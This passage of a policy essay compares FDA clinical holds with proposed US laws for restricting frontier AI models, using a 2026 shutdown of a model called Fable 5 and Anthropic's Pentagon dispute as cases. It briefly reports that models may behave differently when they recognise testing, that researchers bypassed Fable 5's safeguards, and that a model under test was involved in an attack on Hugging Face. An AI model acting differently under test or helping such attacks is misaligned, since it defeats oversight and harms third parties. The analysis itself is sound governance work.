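3. The brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
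4. The application does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
5. A trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women who could have children, merely because the drug might harm reproduction.

The FDA can also object to later and larger trials if the plan is clearly too poorly designed to meet its objectives. It has further grounds for objecting to special kinds of trial, such as emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

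The list limits what the FDA may object to, but applying it takes expertise because no formula determines when a risk is "unreasonable". A chance of serious liver damage might be acceptable in a trial for a fatal cancer but not in one for hay fever. In Kaplow's terms, the deadline is a rule and the first ground is a standard.

The fourth ground prevents a company from benefiting from the deadline by submitting very little. If the application leaves a risk unclear, the FDA can impose a hold because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. The company has to produce the evidence, and the agency has 30 days to notice that something is missing. This ground is narrower than OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard because the regulations specify what an application must contain.

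#### What happens during a hold

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. The director of the responsible review division, or somebody acting for the director, orders the hold. They can do so by telephone, but they must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reason. A fuller written explanation must follow within 30 days.

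Once a hold is in force, the trial can no longer proceed just because the FDA hasn't responded. The company must answer every issue the FDA has raised, and the agency then has 30 days to reply, but the trial cannot proceed until the FDA agrees. The company can also appeal within the agency. A hold has no maximum length, and if all studies under an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

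Suppose the FDA finds on day 28 that an application lacks a study of the drug's effects on the heart. It orders a hold by telephone and sends the company its written reasons by day 58 at the latest. If the missing study takes four months and the agency then takes its full 30 days to respond, the trial starts roughly five to six months late. The company causes most of that delay, but it knows what it has to supply.

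#### How often the FDA imposes holds

Holds are fairly uncommon. In a 2016 study, Lapteva and Pariser found that the FDA's drug centre put about 9 percent of one year's roughly 1,400 applications on hold and let the rest go ahead. The centre was receiving about 27 applications a week.

The low rate of holds doesn't measure the review's full effect. Some dangerous or badly planned trials change before a hold becomes necessary, because companies often consult the FDA before they apply and the agency can settle problems during the 30 days. The rate also doesn't show how many risks reviewers missed.

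Evidence on how long holds last is weaker. The FDA generally may not reveal that an application exists unless it is already public, so outsiders learn of many holds only from company announcements. These come mainly from firms that have to inform their investors, and may not represent holds on university research. The regulations do limit how much of the delay the agency itself can cause.

### Why the drug rules do not transfer easily to models

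The FDA's default applies to a small first step, commonly a trial in a few dozen people who have consented and whose doctors watch them closely. A company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, which requires substantial evidence that the drug works and adequate tests of its safety. For AI, the closest equivalent to a first trial would be access for a few trusted partners. Proposals to apply a default like the FDA's to general release would extend it to a step more like selling a drug.

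A drug trial mainly endangers its participants, who can weigh the risk and leave, whereas an AI-assisted attack that destroys a hospital's records harms patients who never agreed to the risk. A clinical hold works because the company controls the supply of an unapproved drug and can stop giving it to people. An AI developer has similar control over its model only if it has kept the weights to itself.

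FDA reviewers also know fairly well what evidence to ask for. They can compare a new drug with earlier ones, see how animals responded to different doses, and require a low starting dose in humans. Nobody has an equally reliable way to predict from a small test how an AI model will behave once millions of people use it. Some AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which a drug cannot do.

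## Proposals to write an evidence standard into law

The FDA publishes the grounds on which it may stop a trial of a new drug. No American law gives AI developers a comparable list, but since 2025 researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to write one. On the public evidence, none of these proposals would itself have authorised the Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026, though several would have left the Commerce Department free to order it under export-control law.

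### Which developers a law would cover

The simplest proposed trigger is a company's budget. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

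They prefer this to a compute threshold because budgets change more slowly than training methods. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is also hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. If a covered model helps design a more efficient successor, the law also has to specify whether the successor is covered despite using less compute.

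Spending does not indicate whether a particular model is dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what duties it should trigger. They warn against using dangerous capabilities to decide what a law covers, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. That objection is weaker against a law that covers companies by size, requires every covered company to test for dangerous capabilities, and uses the results only to decide on restrictions.

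A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models built by smaller companies.

Anthropic's proposal has the same gap. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget could train a model with 20 times that compute and still not be covered. California's law would at least require that company to report incidents.

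### What would count as evidence of danger

Anthropic's framework concentrates on four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test for them, publish a risk report at least every six months, and engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of that report. A government agency could then act in any of these cases:

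- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed and with their safeguards active, pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm.

Only the last case requires evidence of danger. If a company gave its evaluator two days to study a model that needed two weeks, the agency could bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, much as the FDA can put a clinical trial on hold because information is missing. In extreme cases the agency could also restrict models already in use.

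Anthropic describes several safeguards against misuse of this power. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the listed grounds, not on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require the agency to sue, so that a court imposed the remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, a provisional measure might take effect at once, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could combine these safeguards as they liked.

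Limiting the agency's discretion transfers the judgement to the evaluator, who must decide what risk is "significant" without a numerical threshold or a worked example. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations. If the same agency enforced the law, it would be acting on its own assessment of the risk, so the limit on its discretion works only if separate bodies evaluate and enforce.

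In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill with a much higher threshold. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator that identified an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt one on its own.

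An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill was aligned with Anthropic's June framework, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The bill has a similar structure but replaces "significant risk" with imminent danger and omits automated research from the risks that could justify a block. It would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

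The Atlantic Council article on the Fable 5 shutdown proposes limits on emergency orders. Before suspending public access to a deployed model, the executive branch would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The requirements for written findings and notices come from the laws on sanctions and foreign investment.

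The proposal would also separate testing from enforcement. CAISI would review safety, and BIS could enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The argument for CAISI was that a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an intelligence agency running classified tests. But CAISI's staff now report to the White House, so its finding would be a weaker check than the article assumed in the summer.

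### When the review runs out of time

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI would test the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

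Khan (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Khan accepts that the design avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its customers, and that publicity and liability would be workable for most of what the framework covers. But neither publicity nor liability can undo a catastrophe after a release that CAISI warned against.

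Khan also objects that the deadline would weaken the review just when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations in a year and companies submitted 15 models, companies could release five without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or allowing a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI also does not define "severe risk", although several of the duties depend on that term. Khan expects a long dispute over what counts as a "critical safety incident", because a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

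De Mooy also makes release the default when a review reaches its maximum length, but she leaves the government a way to prevent it. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under an identified legal authority.

Officials would have to give written reasons for each outcome, tied to published standards, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. The staged release of GPT-5.6, for example, would have counted as limited deployment, so officials would have had to explain in writing why the model needed that restriction. De Mooy's list sets the form of the decision, while the published standards would specify how dangerous a model must be for each outcome.

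### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). De Mooy gives its compute threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) and displaced state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have given CAISI a basis in statute and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

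On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes its main requirements as audits and transparency reports. The News International claims that the act would also let the government halt dangerous models. This is doubtful, because summaries of the June draft mention civil penalties but no such power. Six days after that draft appeared, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block models and described this as going beyond existing proposals in Congress. The News International could be right only if the sponsors added the power in July.

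The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the introduced version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different version, which would keep state laws that are more protective, but the text was still unpublished a week later. Obernolte hopes that the House will pass a bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give CAISI $100 million a year until 2029, ten times its present budget. After January, Democrats will control Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)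 calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, does contain a power to shut models down. According to Broadband Breakfast, operators would have 15 days to report "covered incidents" to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order an operator to slow its system down or switch it off after hearing from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not cover that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to others.

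### The designs side by side

The table uses the same six parts as the earlier tables on the speed limit, the EU compute figure and the Fable 5 order.

| Design | What it measures | The level that counts | Standard of proof | Who decides | What follows | When the action lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Risk from models as deployed; faults in reports or evaluations | "Significant risk" of catastrophe, or a listed fault | For danger, a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models in use | The ban ends when the developer corrects the violation |
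| Anthropic, October draft | Danger from hacking, biological weapons or loss of control | More than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The danger is foreseeable and imminent | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspension | No period in press accounts |
| OpenAI | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | None set | None set | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Published findings and recommendations | The review ends at a statutory deadline |
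| FRONTIER Act | Training compute, in the June draft | 10²⁶ FLOP, in the June draft | No finding of danger needed | Auditors check developers | Audits, reports and penalties | No restriction to lapse |
| Atlantic Council | Harm from a deployed model | "Broad, ongoing harm" | A written finding, with no stated probability | CAISI makes the finding; BIS enforces | Suspension, and notice to Congress | After 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence |
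| De Mooy | Compute or capability as a screen, then test results | Left to published standards | Also left to published standards | The reviewing agency, with an appeal elsewhere | One of five outcomes | The review has a maximum length, then release |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | A company's AI research spending | $1 billion a year | Last year's spending or this year's plans | Left open | Left open | When past and planned spending are both below the figure |

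### The Fable 5 order under each design

Each design can be tested by assuming it was in force in June 2026, with its evaluators and agencies ready. On 12 June, officials had Amazon's report of a bypass with one working exploit, an unexplained NSA check, and a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Nobody has publicly identified a victim of the bypass.

| Design | Could it have authorised the shutdown on 12 June? | Whose finding would have mattered, and when? |
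|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | Not on the public evidence | An independent evaluator's or Anthropic's own, before or after release |
| Anthropic, October draft | No | A judge's, after a request from Commerce |
| OpenAI | No, at any stage | CAISI's, before release, as advice |
| FRONTIER Act | Very probably not | An auditor's, at regular intervals |
| Atlantic Council | No | CAISI's, after release |
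| De Mooy | Only by using another law and giving written reasons | The reviewing agency's, mainly before release |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No | None about the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Homeland Security's, after a covered incident |

Under Anthropic's June framework, Amazon could not have served as the independent evaluator, because the framework excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials would have had to send the report to another evaluator and wait for its answer. That evaluator would have considered how much of the model's hacking ability the bypass unlocked while the other safeguards were still working, which was the main point in dispute. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce the results, the evaluator would probably not have found a significant catastrophic risk.

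An optional clause in the framework bars the agency from treating a developer worse for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or evaluation record. Under that clause, officials also could not have relied on Anthropic's alleged "lack of seriousness".

Anthropic has an interest in rules that would have kept Fable 5 online. It published the June framework on 10 June, two days before the order, so that text cannot have been a response to it. The October draft came after the shutdown, and the order would have fallen much further short of its standard than of the June framework's, because one exploit is very weak evidence of an imminent billion-dollar loss.

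A new law would not have stopped Lutnick from sending his letter unless it also limited his existing powers. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's June framework propose no such limit. The Atlantic Council's requirement of a CAISI finding would have applied to BIS directly, and the October draft would prohibit other agencies from halting a model. But unless that prohibition also covered restrictions with the same practical effect as a halt, Commerce could argue that it did not apply to Lutnick's letter, which formally required only a licence for foreign users.

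Under the Atlantic Council's time limits, the committees would have received a written finding by the evening of 14 June if officials had made one when they sent the letter. That was four days before members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, because it would have expired on 12 July and Lutnick had withdrawn the controls by 30 June.

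De Mooy's rules would have mattered most before the release on 9 June. A written outcome would have shown whether the government approved that release or merely did not object, and what officials already knew about the safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 12 June identified its legal authority, as De Mooy requires, but did not tie its reasons to a published standard or give Anthropic a defined way to end the restriction.

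The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered Fable 5. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which is impossible for a model three days old. Homeland Security could argue that the "system" includes the older Claude service. Without that reading, the act would exempt new models when officials know least about them.

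### Whether harm must already be under way

Read literally, the Atlantic Council's bar rules out preventive emergency orders. Suppose CAISI learns a week after a model's release that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet done so. There is no ongoing harm, so officials could not suspend the model under the emergency rule until someone had used it to cause harm. By then, suspension would do little to contain an outbreak. In the break-even calculation, stakes this high justify withdrawing a model at a fairly low probability of danger, well before any harm occurs.

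The article's best defence is that this bar applies only to emergencies. The article also recommends published criteria for restricting a deployed model, with a notice period before an order takes effect. Those criteria could let officials act on a risk, and safety reviews would find some dangers earlier. The requirement of ongoing harm would then determine only whether a model stays available while the developer responds. Leaving the model available makes sense for an ordinary bypass, because the notice period gives the developer time to repair the fault, as Anthropic eventually did with its new classifier.

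This defence works for dangers that testers find before release, and for those that take attackers longer than the notice period to exploit. It fails for a severe flaw that somebody discovers after release and can use the same day. One could count exposure to such a flaw as itself an ongoing harm, but then nearly every vulnerability would meet the bar.

A better repair would keep the written finding, the notice to Congress and the expiry date, and allow an order when serious harm is likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could finish. If the notice period were two weeks, officials would have to show why they expected harm within those two weeks. This would define "imminent". Press accounts of Anthropic's October draft do not describe such a definition. The rule would also suit dangers that develop slowly. A group that needs eight months to build a weapon with a model's help poses no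 imminent threat for most of that time, but officials could use the ordinary procedure against the model from the start.

The 30-day expiry is another reason to accept weaker evidence for a temporary order, because a mistake costs less. The invented figures in the break-even calculation put the cost of withdrawing a safe model at 0.5 billion dollars and the harm from a dangerous one at 10 billion. If a 30-day suspension costs a tenth as much as a full withdrawal, it pays once the probability of that harm occurring during the 30 days exceeds

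0.05 / (0.05 + 10) ≈ 0.5 percent

Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.5 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance at short notice, so a statute would do better to specify the evidence needed for an emergency order. For example, it could require an independent team to reproduce the bypass and show that it gives attackers a serious capability that they cannot get from other available models. Based on public information about Fable 5, officials could probably have met the first condition but not the second.

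The renewal rule could also let an order lapse after 30 days even though the developer refuses to fix the danger, because officials may have no "new evidence" if the danger hasn't changed. A new test showing that the flaw remains should be enough for renewal.

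## The case for fixing the evidence in advance

A government that publishes a threshold has to choose, test and defend a measure before any model crosses the threshold. Supporters argue that doing this work early lets developers and customers plan, requires officials to treat similar models alike, and gives courts and legislators a standard to check decisions against. They also argue that officials find it harder to punish critics or favour insiders, and that a government that has committed to a threshold finds it harder to ignore a danger.

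### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow's 1992 article compares what rules and standards cost when lawmakers write them, when people decide how to act, and when officials apply them. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to settle the content beforehand, but standards cost more to use because each company pays for advice on how officials might read them, and each official has to work out what they require. People also follow a standard less closely if finding out what it requires is expensive. Rules are therefore better when similar situations come up often, and standards are better when situations are rare or vary widely.

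If a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard, and saves *s* each time somebody uses it, it pays for itself once the number of uses, *n*, is large enough that

*n* × *s* > *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold for AI models costs an extra 30 million dollars to write and saves the developer and the agency a combined 2 million per release. It breaks even at the 15th release, which has to come within two years if changes in the technology make the threshold useless after that. But if 10,000 business customers also save 1,000 dollars each per release because they know what could make them lose access to a model, the total saving rises to 12 million per release and the threshold breaks even by the third.

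Kaplow wasn't writing about AI, but his reasoning suggests that a detailed rule for a danger nobody has seen isn't worth writing. Procedural rules are different because the same questions arise in every case: who decides, how strong the evidence must be, how much notice the company gets and when the order ends. A legislature can answer them once, even if it can't describe the next dangerous capability.

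A decision under a standard can also guide later cases, but only if officials publish it. The Commerce Department did not publish its final evaluation of Fable 5.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, cared more about justice to individuals than about cost. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he accepts that officials need discretion because no rule fits every case, and tries to remove only unnecessary discretion. Lawmakers and agencies can *confine* discretion by setting its outer limits, *structure* it by controlling how officials act within those limits, and *check* it by having someone else review the result. For structuring, Davis recommends open plans, policy statements, rules, findings, reasons and precedents, along with fair informal procedures.

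The Fable 5 order had almost none of this structure. The classified US cyber threshold may confine the officials who apply it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act barely confines the Commission's power to recall a model, though Article 94 structures that power by requiring stated grounds and a hearing. Davis also urged agencies to write rules as they gain experience instead of waiting for the legislature, and BIS could publish criteria for AI models without a new statute.

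### Planning around a threshold

Published figures help companies plan, as Nvidia's chip designs and the EU's compute figure show. But they help only while the government sticks to them, and Nvidia learned from the letter about the H20 that the government might not.

The best evidence about customers comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. After the government announced in February 2026 that it was cutting off the company, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fears and doubts. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's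 tools.

A capability threshold would not have helped Fable 5's customers much, because they could not have predicted that researchers would find a bypass within days. A notice period and a fixed end date would have helped them more.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, two American think tanks, predict a wider effect. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Out of Control, they say they expect unexplained orders to make companies "slow-walk new models". This is plausible but so far unconfirmed. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July and began releasing Astra in September, but outsiders can't tell whether fear of an order delayed either model.

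### Treating similar models alike

The day after the Fable 5 order, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that similar cases deserve similar treatment. In his article, which Homeland Security Newswire also carried, he argued that if hacking ability justified the order, other laboratories with comparable models should have received letters too. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to send any.

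Officials treated the companies differently, but the cases may not have been alike. If officials were right that the bypass could give access to the full abilities of Mythos, Fable 5 differed from a weaker model that could only produce the same exploit. A published test would have required officials to show this difference.

The chip controls support this argument better because the published rule of October 2022 extended a test that had first applied only to Nvidia to every manufacturer. But a numerical threshold guarantees equal treatment only in what it measures, as the different treatment of the A100 and the A800 showed. Because the rule was public, anyone could see why the two chips were treated differently, and BIS could hear complaints and correct the rule.

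### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of whether standards help courts check officials and protect critics. But it concerned government purchasing, and neither statute involved controls the public release of models.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services.

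Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

#### The stated grounds

Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contains the government's whole rationale. The table compares its main claims with the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

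| Claim in the memorandum | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it |
| The model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data | A delivered model does not change, and the department tests each replacement |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | It sought no restrictions beyond its usage policy; Michael later cited talk of the department calling to request exceptions |
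| Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an operation | One executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object |
| It acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" | This was speech that the Constitution protects |

The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only ground specific to Anthropic. But on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract, which made the government's claim of distrust hard to believe.

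#### Two courts and two definitions

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had violated section 3252 of title 10. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the two cases rest on the same facts and record.

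| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| The department's failure to follow required procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| What prompted the designation | In substantial part, Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stays in force |

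The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority relied on Claude's past refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

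On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He cites the court's reversal of rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

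#### What the rulings say about judicial checks

The same conduct by the same company met one definition of "supply chain risk" but not another, largely because the second comes from a statute that requires an "adversary". A legislature can therefore limit officials by wording a trigger narrowly.

A broad evidentiary threshold does little to limit an agency's discretion. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description fits every large language model. If unpredictability and a disagreement over terms are enough, the statute lets a secretary choose which supplier to exclude without evidence that its product is more dangerous than others. A threshold needs to specify evidence that would distinguish one model from another.

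Procedural requirements also depend on judges' willingness to enforce them. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and to explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth wrote to the committees without saying which alternatives he had considered. In the Fable 5 case, legislators had no comparable notice. Export-control decisions are also largely exempt from ordinary court review, so Anthropic might have been unable to enforce even a precise published threshold.

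### Punishing critics

The California court inferred retaliation mainly from timing and the government's own words. Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, accused the company of "arrogance", and announced the penalty before the formal process had produced a justification. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. When it declined to suspend the designation in April, it had already identified the company's refusal as the impetus (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

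The California court has the better argument on motive. The contract dispute plainly started the quarrel, but the memorandum lists hostile statements to the press as a reason the risk had grown, which is very hard to reconcile with there being no connection at all.

The government's defenders have a reasonable point about purchasing. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The California court accepted that the department could choose another supplier. That choice needs no finding of danger. But Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, was a penalty and needed much more justification.

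A written standard did not deter officials, but it helped Anthropic win one of its two cases. Even so, the company waited 27 days for a preliminary injunction, and its customers were already looking for alternatives. If the statute had required, for example, a demonstrated way to tamper with a delivered model, "trust" and press interviews would have been irrelevant, and the government would have had almost nothing to put in the memorandum. Hegseth might still have acted.

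The claim that the Fable 5 order was retaliation is also unproven. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) treats the order as an escalation of the same campaign, but concedes that it may have been only "a misguided security measure". Lawfare reports that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but his approval does not establish why Lutnick signed it.

Published thresholds also leave room for selective enforcement, a kind of power Davis wrote about at length. If every leading model crosses a threshold and officials can choose whether to investigate, they can start with their critics, just as police can choose which speeding driver to stop. The remedy is to make the first consequence automatic, such as an examination of every model above the threshold, or to publish the reasons for not investigating some.

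### Insiders, and who writes the threshold

In spring 2026, after the White House stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview, Chilson argued that informal decisions favour insiders and people with connections. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, and adds that such decisions make planning impossible and invite corruption. The White House's handling of its August framework is good evidence of unequal access, but no public evidence shows that any large laboratory received a more lenient decision in return.

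Publishing a threshold moves some of the lobbying to the stage when officials write it. Large developers are well placed to help, because they know the technology and have staff for the purpose. They could gain in several ways:

- Suppose audits and reports cost 10 million dollars a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning 50 billion, but 5 percent for one earning 200 million. Revenue floors like those in Anthropic's framework reduce this advantage by exempting smaller developers.
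- The company that proposes a measure may know how its next model will score on it. Officials should therefore check OpenAI's proposed perplexity test on other developers' models before they adopt it.
- A single federal law is cheaper to follow than several state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint would write the main state requirements into federal law and then stop states from adding their own, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI already has to prepare for most of those requirements, so it would give up little.

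Some critics suspect that Anthropic benefited from the shutdown. Chilson and Thierer think the company may see it as "a partial win" because it set a precedent for licensing. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* makes a similar argument. Anthropic wanted a law that could block unsafe models and might gain if Congress passed one, but there is no evidence that it wanted its best product taken offline for weeks.

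A threshold can be sound even if a company has an interest in it. Chip companies told BIS that its first formula for processing performance was ambiguous, and BIS fixed it. Public comments have an advantage over private review of a draft by a few companies, because rivals and independent researchers can answer them. Davis favoured public rulemaking for much the same reason.

### Committing a government to act

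A government with discretion may ignore a danger because acting on it would cost a popular company money, though most complaints about discretion concern officials who do too much. A published threshold could make the danger harder to ignore, since journalists and legislators could see that a model had crossed it and ask why the government had not acted.

Fixing the evidence in advance can also make it easier to challenge an agency in court for failing to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, but left an exception where the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its power. If an AI law says that an agency "may" act, the agency will probably be safe from review when it does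 nothing, but if the law says that it "must" examine any model above a stated threshold, a challenger has a much better chance of forcing it to start.

The cases offer only mixed support. OpenAI applied its own Critical label to Astra even though this put it at some disadvantage and the wording would have let it avoid doing so. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause before the pledge could bind it. The Trump administration never enforced the published licence requirement for model weights and let some H200 chips go to China despite the published limits.

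A published commitment therefore makes a retreat visible but does not prevent it. A badly written threshold could even give officials an excuse not to act. An official who wanted to avoid dealing with the attack on Hugging Face could say, perhaps correctly, that it fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. No official is known to have said this, but it is a foreseeable result of writing the definition too narrowly.

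### Objections to discretion and objections to any release power

Critics of the Fable 5 order often combine two objections, one to officials acting without a standard and the other to any government power to stop a release, however well the rules are written. If the government published a precise threshold and applied it faithfully to every developer, secrecy, surprise and unequal treatment would largely disappear, but delay, the cost to small companies and possible limits on free speech would remain.

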